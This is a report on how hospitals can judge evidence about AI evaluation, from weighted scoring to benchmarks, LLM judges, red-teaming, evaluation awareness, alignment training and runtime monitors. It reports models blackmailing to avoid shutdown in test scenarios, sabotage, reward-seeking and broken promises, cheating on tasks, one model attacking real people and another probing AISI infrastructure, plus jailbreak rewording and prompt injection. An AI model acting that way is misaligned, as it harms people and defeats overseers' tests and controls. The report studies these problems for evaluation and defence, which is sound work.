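Other lists emphasise different criteria. Axelsson's criteria for intrusion detection include how well the detector resists attacks on itself and how many false alarms its operator can handle. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* requires that each task have a known solution and not appear in the model's training data, so that the model cannot answer from memory. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommended practices from 52 studies and identified construct validity as a key challenge.

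The lists differ mainly because they serve different people. Mougan and colleagues count access to sensitive parts of a model as a burden on its developer, while a deployer would usually welcome more access. Their criteria also leave out who does the testing, which is the main concern of Thurnherr and colleagues, who say much less about whether an evaluation detects the harm. A hospital would need to add criteria to either list.

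### Weighted scores and minimum requirements

A common way to combine criteria is to score each method on each criterion, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. In the invented example below, effectiveness means finding missing allergies. Feasibility excludes cost, because the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for UK officials, advises comparing costs separately. The weights are for effectiveness, feasibility and acceptability, in that order.

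| Method | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Acceptability | Total with weights of 50%, 25%, 25% | Total with weights of 30%, 40%, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors check 300 summaries against the records | 80 | 30 | 70 | 65 | 57 |
| An LLM judge checks the same 300 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 61 |
| Automated groundedness score | 10 | 90 | 80 | 47.5 | 63 |

The second set of weights reverses the ranking and puts the groundedness score first, although it would find hardly any missing allergies. This can happen because weighted scoring lets good performance on one criterion offset poor performance on another. *Surrogate Weight Research* calls such methods compensatory.

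A minimum requirement prevents this. If the hospital rejects any method that scores below 50 for effectiveness, the groundedness score is out whatever the weights. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* also has analysts discard options that fail a minimum standard before they score the rest. (It supplements an earlier edition of the UK government's *The Green Book*, its appraisal manual, which a new edition replaced in February 2026.)

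Even with the minimum requirement, the choice between the doctors and the LLM judge depends on the weights. The UK guidance recommends "swing weighting", in which a criterion's weight reflects how much the options differ on it and how much that difference matters. Safety is important in a family car, but it should have little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. Similarly, effectiveness would have little weight if all of the hospital's methods were about equally effective. That is sensible if the methods are all good, but if they are all poor, the hospital would still choose the most convenient one, so it needs the minimum requirement as well.

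Sometimes no method will meet the minimum. The hospital could then improve one of the methods, restrict the tool to patients whose allergies a doctor has already checked, or not use the tool. Lowering the minimum until a method passes would defeat its purpose.

### Are the scores too precise?

Few people could defend giving the LLM judge 60 for effectiveness rather than 55 or 65, yet the totals in the table differ by as little as two points. Danielson and Ekenberg similarly argue that the usual ways of obtaining weights require too much precision, time and effort. The UK guidance itself rejects simple scoring and weighting for its "lack of transparency and objectivity".

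The guidance gives an example in which a slight change in the weights reverses the result. Option A first beats option C by 85 to 78.5, then loses by 82.5 to 83. However, these totals use a score of 80 for option C on the first criterion, while an earlier table in the same guidance gives it 40. With a score of 40 for option C, option A would have won both times.

The usual reply is to vary the scores and weights and see whether the winner changes. If the hospital divides the remaining weight equally between feasibility and acceptability, the groundedness score beats the doctors' check only when effectiveness has less than a third of the weight. The committee can therefore decide whether effectiveness deserves more or less than a third without agreeing on an exact weight. If small changes reverse the result, as they do with the doctors' check and the LLM judge, the hospital should treat the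 methods as tied and look for better evidence about them.

Danielson and Ekenberg examine another remedy, in which people only rank the criteria and a formula converts the ranking into weights. One common formula gives three ranked criteria weights of about 61%, 28% and 11%. The committee has less to decide, but the weights are just as exact as before, and their values now come from the formula.

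A committee that discusses the options without scoring them still has to judge how much effectiveness to give up for convenience, and nobody can check afterwards how it did so. Scores at least let people see where they disagree, but a total of 63 against 61 is a poor reason to prefer one method to another.

Minimum requirements can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Suppose a tester deletes allergies from 50 summaries, and the hospital accepts only methods that find at least 45 of the deletions (90%). A method that finds 90% of deletions in the long run would fail this trial by chance about 38% of the time, while one that finds 80% would pass about 5% of the time. With 500 deletions and a pass mark of 435 (87%), the better method would fail only about 1% of the time and the weaker one would almost never pass.

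## How strong is the evidence for ways of testing a system before release?

To apply a minimum requirement for effectiveness, the hospital needs to know how many missing allergies each method would find. Most studies of testing methods examine narrower questions, such as whether a benchmark measures the quality in its title, or whether a developer changed anything after an outside test. These studies still give a fair idea of how far a buyer can rely on a good result, which for several methods is less than the buyer might assume.

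### Benchmarks

A developer that publishes a high score on a safety benchmark invites buyers to conclude that its model is safe. The score supports that conclusion only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers support the construct validity of their benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, the latest from 2024, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these papers using the same list of questions.

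Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether one model outscored another by chance.

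These percentages are approximate. Second reviewers rechecked 46 of the papers, and their average agreement with the first reviewers was 0.524, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and full agreement gives 1. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The standard for "evidence" was also low, since it included authors' suggestions that their design captured what users want. But a benchmark may work well even if its makers never showed that it does, so the review is a good reason to ask for evidence about a particular benchmark but can't show which ones to ignore.

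AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used safety benchmarks, are collections of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The requests have two weaknesses, according to *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026). Many use blatantly alarming language that a real attacker would probably avoid, and many are close to duplicates. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unlike any other in the set, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

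Researchers tested ten models on reworded requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with the alarming language removed but the harmful intent kept. The average share of requests that drew a harmful and usable answer rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. The original scores therefore seem to measure mainly whether the models recognised alarming words.

Developers have since replaced some of the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4. The exact size of the effect depends on whether the new requests were as harmful as the old ones and whether an LLM judge graded the answers correctly. But a change this large would remain even if many of the grades were wrong. A buyer who sees a 96% refusal rate on such a benchmark should not expect the model to refuse 96% of harmful requests when someone words them carefully.

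A benchmark score can also hide how a system fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved. Reliability here means whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes and can predict when it is likely to fail. The researchers call the findings preliminary because the study used only a few benchmarks.

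Suppose two summarisers each include the allergy for 90% of test records. The first always fails on scanned records, which make up the other 10%, so the hospital can send those to a doctor. The second fails at random. A single run gives both tools the same score. If the hospital runs every record five times, the first tool succeeds all five times on 90% of records, while the second does so on about 59% (0.9⁵).

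NIST has drafted guidance on these problems, AI 800-2, for deployers as well as developers and outside evaluators. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation but recommends them as a useful tool for organisations short of time, expertise or money. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the January 2026 draft describes benchmarks as best suited to structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers. They work less well for subjective tasks or for systems that people use interactively, and much of what a hospital would want to know about a summariser falls into these categories.

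The draft asks evaluators to write down what they want to know and whether a benchmark measures it directly or only stands in for it. It also asks them to report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers. In a more serious case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure.

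A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly scores 80% on those questions, but its expected score on similar new questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 86%. Another model that scores 84% may be no better. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reports that a second NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes between these two scores and warns that they can differ. NIST tried its statistical approach on 22 models and three common benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

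Most buyers want the figure for new questions. But the hospital can use it only to drop a clearly weak model from its list, because neither figure covers missing allergies.

### Use-case test sets and expert grading

A use-case test set is supposed to predict how an application will perform in use. The argument for it is mostly statistical. If the hospital's 300 old records resemble the ones the tool will summarise, and the doctors grade the summaries correctly, the error rate in the test should be close to the error rate in the clinic.

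Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If a tool makes no serious errors in n independent cases, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at the 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A tool that makes no errors on 300 test records could still have an error rate of about 1%. At 2,000 summaries a week, that would mean 20 bad summaries a week.

The limit is higher for smaller groups. If a tenth of the hospital's records are scanned, a random sample of 300 will contain about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. The hospital could instead test 150 scanned and 150 typed records, and finding no errors would then put the limit at about 2% for each group. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend random or stratified sampling (drawing separately from each group), and argue that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a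 large one.

It is harder to establish whether the records resemble future ones. Many respondents to VentureBeat's August survey had seen a system pass internal tests and then fail in front of a customer, but the survey doesn't show how many systems failed or whether the firms had tested them on realistic cases. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. The gap between test and use is smaller for a hospital testing one tool on its own records than for a laboratory testing a model for every possible use, so Mallen's point favours use-case test sets more than it counts against them. The gap grows again when the hospital adds a clinic or a supplier changes its letter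 template.

The graders are another source of error. Three psychiatrists who assessed the safety of language models barely agreed, and two reviewers of an interviewing agent differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The experts who coded papers for Bean and colleagues also often disagreed. These studies used different tasks and statistics, so they don't give a general rate of disagreement, but they suggest caution about broad questions such as "Is this summary safe?" Two doctors will probably agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether a summary lists a recorded allergy.

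The hospital can check this easily by having two doctors grade the same 50 summaries without seeing each other's marks. If they disagree about five, there is little point in comparing a tool with a 3% failure rate to one with 4%. The Princeton researchers found a related problem in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark with mistakes in its answer key. An agent that was confident and right could lose marks for overconfidence. When the researchers removed the known mistakes, the agents' scores for predicting their own failures rose in almost every case.

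### LLM judges

An LLM judge is meant to approximate an expert's verdict on far more outputs than an expert could read. Testing whether it does requires comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same outputs, including outputs with real faults.

Bean and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind when they used GPT-4o mini to screen papers for their review. They compared its decisions on 50 papers with human labels, and it achieved an F1 score of 84%. People then checked the 522 papers the model had kept. This removed papers it had wrongly kept but could not recover papers it had wrongly rejected. Similarly, if the hospital's doctors reviewed only the summaries that an LLM judge had flagged, they would miss any errors in the rest.

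In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI used LLM judges to look for signs that AI models had sabotaged research tasks. People reviewed some of the flagged cases and found that all of those were false alarms. This would happen even with a good judge if no model had sabotaged anything. The lack of a confirmed case was a more serious problem, because it left the researchers with little to tune the judges on and no way to learn from these results how much real sabotage the judges would miss. They relied on human review instead.

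For another AISI test, which looked for cheating, the team had real examples to check its automated monitor against. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on cheating that people had identified by hand. The team still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

The hospital can make its own examples by deleting allergies from good summaries. Once it knows the judge's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, it can correct the judge's raw result:

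true failure rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of summaries, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The corrected failure rate is 0.02/0.70, or about 3%. If the false-alarm rate is really 8%, the corrected failure rate is 5.6%, and if it is 12%, the corrected rate is zero. A judge can therefore be good at sorting summaries and still give a poor estimate of how often the tool fails. Deleted allergies may also be easier to spot than the omissions a real tool makes, which would make the 80% detection rate too high.

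Judges can have biases as well as random errors. When Souly and colleagues asked models to compare two transcripts, they randomised the order to avoid position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. A hospital that uses a judge to compare two summarisers can run each comparison in both orders and see how often the verdict changes. It would also be sensible to base the judge on a different model from the summarisers, because the same model might misread a letter in the same way.

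A deployer can reasonably use an LLM judge to decide which outputs an expert should read first. To report a failure rate based on the judge's verdicts, the deployer needs the judge's error rates measured on the same kind of material, because a judge's accuracy on conference papers or computer code is weak evidence of its accuracy on discharge letters.

### Red-teaming

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If a tester hides an instruction in a referral letter and the summariser follows it, the hospital doesn't need statistics to know it has a problem. If the attacks fail, there may still be a weakness that the team lacked the skills, access or time to find.

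Recent results make it unwise to assume that a model's safeguards cannot be bypassed. The UK government's December 2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the institute's tests of leading models. Every system tested had safeguards that could be bypassed. But the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

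Time to first success is a useful measure because it lets a buyer compare two systems that both eventually fail. But it reflects how hard a weakness is to find more than how hard it is to use. After one person spends several hours finding a universal jailbreak, others may be able to copy it in minutes.

It also matters whether the attacker can adapt. When Golchin and Wetter let their automated process revise its requests after each refusal, it succeeded with 90% to 100% of them within a few rounds. Testers who work through a fixed list of known attacks should expect to find much less, so a vendor that advertises a successful red-team exercise should be able to say whether its testers used a fixed list or could adapt their attacks.

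Different teams will find different weaknesses, and a deployer can use the overlap to estimate how many remain. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses in the summariser and a second team, working separately, finds 15, five of which are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found a quarter of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found a quarter of all the weaknesses, the total is about 15/0.25, or 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

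This method assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The hospital may also be able to afford only one team. If so, it should at least record the hours, the access and the kinds of attack the team tried, so that nobody later assumes the system has no weaknesses because the team found none.

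### When the model may know it is being tested

All these methods rely on a system behaving in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine this. Souly and colleagues tried to measure this awareness in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They used simulated scenarios in which each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. The models had chances to sabotage safety research, for example by doing the work badly on purpose.

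Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any model. But across the scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The researchers acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it.

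Newer models consider whether they are being tested far more often. AISI returned to the subject in December 2026 with Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, and an accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The tests differed, so the rise from 17% to 96% is not a measured trend, but few evaluators could now assume that a leading model won't suspect it is being tested.

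A simple calculation shows why this weakens a clean result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in use, and a test would expose such a model 90% of the time if the model did not recognise the test. In the worst case, a model that recognises the test always behaves well. If q is the initial chance of misbehaviour, d the detection rate and a the chance of recognition, then

chance of misbehaviour after a clean result = q(1 − d(1 − a)) / (q(1 − d(1 − a)) + 1 − q)

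| Chance that the model recognises the test | Effective detection rate | Chance of misbehaviour after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 17% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 45% | 5.8% |
| 96% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

In the bottom row, the evaluators learn almost nothing, since the chance only falls from 10% to 9.7%. The 96% reported for Mythos 5.2 doesn't justify such a bleak conclusion, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without being sure, and even a model that is sure may behave as it would outside a test.

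Evaluators lack a measurement of how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.2, which used tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, those readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a clean result is less reassuring if the model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, whereas a model that plays along with an obviously artificial scenario might behave better in real use.

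In later AISI tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models held back because they knew they were being tested. Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way.

The possibility that a model thinks a test is simulated weakens a bad result less than a good one. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated recreations of the situation. In these, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real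 people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

How much this applies to a hospital depends on what it tests. Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by an unusual task and suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting. When they ran ordinary coding tasks through their most realistic set-up, even the best model could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise as tests. Summarising a normal patient record is an ordinary task, so the hospital mainly has to make the setting realistic.

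The hospital can run the tool on live records for a few weeks without showing the summaries to the treating doctors, then grade them afterwards. The model would receive the same input as it will after release. A red-team test with a hidden instruction is easier for the model to recognise as a test, so the hospital should trust a clean result from it less.

### Third-party evaluation

Outside testers are supposed to check a developer's claims and notice what its own staff missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives both as reasons for external testing, along with greater transparency. In September 2026, NPR reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed a document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices.

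Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make even independent evaluations less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

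*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, looks for evidence that developers act on what outside testers find. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 findings about leading models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

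Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86.0%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

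The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. A developer might fix a weakness quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or include the fix in its next model without crediting the people who reported it. In the study's data, these cases look the same as inaction. The study also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether in-house findings fare any better.

For a deployer, though, an unannounced fix has much of the same practical effect as no fix. If an outside report finds that a model leaks confidential text and the developer says nothing, the hospital can't tell whether the version it rents is still affected without asking the vendor or repeating the test. Unlike most outside evaluators, a hospital that commissions the test itself can refuse to sign the contract until the vendor has fixed the fault and the tester has checked the repair.

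An organisation reading an outside report should check what the testers tried to establish. Because the software around a model affects its results, OpenAI recommends that reports state which claim the test set-up could support. A report that a model resisted attacks as a plain chatbot doesn't show that the same model would resist them when it has access to patient records.

| Method | Best evidence | Main gap |
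|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Bean and colleagues: 53.4% of 445 papers offered evidence of construct validity. Golchin and Wetter: refusals collapsed when alarming words disappeared | Whether a score predicts behaviour in a particular product |
| Use-case test sets and expert grading | Sampling theory: no errors in 300 cases means an error rate below about 1%, if the cases are representative and the grades correct | How well results predict performance in use |
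| LLM judges | Souly and colleagues: every flag that people reviewed was a false alarm | Detection rates for real faults in the deployer's own material |
| Red-teaming | UK government: every system tested was vulnerable, but finding a universal jailbreak took about 40 times longer | How many weaknesses remain after a team finds none |
| Third-party evaluation | Belfer Center: no specific, proportionate public response to 86.0% of significant-risk findings | Whether developers made changes that they did not announce |

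## How strong is the evidence for safety training, runtime monitoring and human review?

Once doctors start using the summariser, the hospital depends on the model's alignment training, automatic monitoring and its own staff to prevent or catch the faults that testing missed. Researchers have run careful experiments on all three, but mostly in settings unlike a hospital. They have studied models in invented dilemmas, filters facing hostile users, and people judging one image or question at a time.

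### Alignment training

The hospital can choose how its model was alignment-trained only by choosing a different model, so it needs to know whether a model that behaved well in its developer's tests will also behave well in a clinic.

Training a model on cases like those in a test can raise its score without making it much safer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) with fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the AI chose not to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material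 it fell to about 1%.

Training on these test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that received some of this training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those it was trained on.

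In a different dataset, the model advises users who face ethical dilemmas, so it never has to resist temptation itself. Training on this dataset matched the best result on the three tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced the model that did best in an older version of the audit.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the answers therefore matters a great deal, but rewriting may improve them in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the ethical reasoning made the difference.

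Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains the blackmail. A vendor could run into a similar gap if it turns its summariser into an agent that also sends referrals. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Vendors often give a rented model their own product name, so the hospital should test the tool under the name and instructions it will have in use.

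### Does good behaviour carry over?

Other researchers have had mixed results. A team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained open-weight models on documents explaining their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, harmful behaviour in shutdown scenarios fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method reduced the rates to 14% and 48%.

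Li's team also gave two identical models the same examples of cheese preferences, but different documents explaining them. The model whose documents appealed to pro-American values then took pro-American positions on policy. The other model's documents appealed to affordability, and it came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion. This is good evidence that explanations can affect how a model generalises, although the team did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

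OpenAI found that such effects can fade. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, and the model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored much the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

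Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but their training exercises were aimed at harmlessness. That is an easier test than training for general reasoning, and this difference may partly explain the disagreement. The two companies also used different models and documents.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes another OpenAI experiment, which had better results. The company added a small number of realistic conversations to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness in them. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health, and the model kept more of its good behaviour when researchers later fine-tuned it on harmful material. This last result matters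 to deployers because vendors often fine-tune the models they rent.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was more cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over better than other training and said that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. None of these experiments measured whether a model leaves allergies out of summaries, which even a model with excellent values could do if it missed a line in a scanned letter.

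### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Reinforcement learning is meant to teach a model to do what users need, but the model may instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader (the person or software that scores its outputs) to reward. Researchers call this reward-seeking. In one example, a model answered "4" when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

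Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure the tendency. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses a style when the grader likes it and users do not) − (how often the second copy uses the same style when users like it and the grader does not)

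If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points, so the model tends to follow the grader. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. The test needs both copies, since a single copy might use the style only because the documents mentioned it so often.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap grew as training went on. When the model had to choose between two authorities, neither of which was the grader, its preferences stayed comparatively flat and near zero.

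The researchers then tested honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The measure was tested on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The change was much smaller for a second such model, which had learned this behaviour less strongly.

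A reward-seeking model could do well on alignment tests and behave worse when it believes nobody is grading it. This adds to the problem of evaluation awareness, since the model must both recognise a test and care about the score. Because o3 is an older model and the run left out safety training, the effect may differ in size in current products. A hospital can't measure this gap in behaviour in a model it rents, but it can ask the developer whether anyone has measured it.

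### What a buyer can compare

Published comparisons of finished models are easier to use. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

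A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to influence a purchase, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is harder to interpret. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The difference between the leading models could therefore come from a single scenario that will never arise in the buyer's product.

CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives quite different figures from Gray Swan's. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best cheating score, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have scored 39% or worse, although OpenAI's models did very well in Gray Swan's. The two organisations set different tasks and may have tested different versions of the models.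 Both found that Grok models cheat a lot.

Counts of cheating also depend on the search method. When NIST used a tool to search old benchmark runs for cheating, people confirmed every case NIST reported, but the tool could have missed others. NIST therefore asked readers to treat the figures as what the tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

A model can also rank well on one risk and badly on another. The part of Gray Swan's tracker that covers prompt injection is more relevant to a summariser that reads letters from outside the hospital. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a deployer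 hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in.

Gray Swan wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had 50 opportunities in a day and an independent 0.8% probability of cheating at each one, it would have about a 33% chance of cheating at least once. Test scenarios offer stronger temptations than most office work, so the true figure could be much lower. But even the best model in the table needs some supervision.

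### How runtime monitors work

The most common automatic monitor is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "harmful". An input classifier reads what the user sends, and an output classifier reads the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. The operator sets a threshold above which the software blocks the exchange or raises an alarm.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained input and output classifiers on generated examples of permitted and prohibited requests, mainly about dangerous weapons. Of 10,000 generated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' conversations and increased the computation needed to run it by 23.7%.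 A few participants in a public challenge still got past them.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a system that needs much less computing in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A quick check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which therefore runs only occasionally. The system wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing required by roughly 1%. At these refusal rates, the older system would wrongly block about eight of 2,000 weekly summaries, and the newer one about one.

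These results show that a well-resourced developer can build an effective filter for a narrow class of dangerous content. They come from the company that built the filters, and they don't show how well a classifier would handle a hospital's problems. A filter for weapons instructions would not flag a patient summary that omits an allergy. Because real faults are rare, alarms are also less useful, even at a low false-alarm rate.

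A buyer should also ask how much a monitor adds to the model's own refusals. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) raises this question, which a detection rate alone can't settle. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and a monitor flags 90 of the same 100. If the monitor flagged the same 90 that the model refused, it stopped nothing extra. If the requests it flagged include all ten that the model answered, it stopped every one that the model failed to refuse.

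### Reading a model's internal signals

Some monitors examine the activations inside a model, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary model with three neurons. A researcher has the model process many texts about cats and averages the activations, which come to (0.8, 0, 0.35). These numbers define a direction that stands for "cat".

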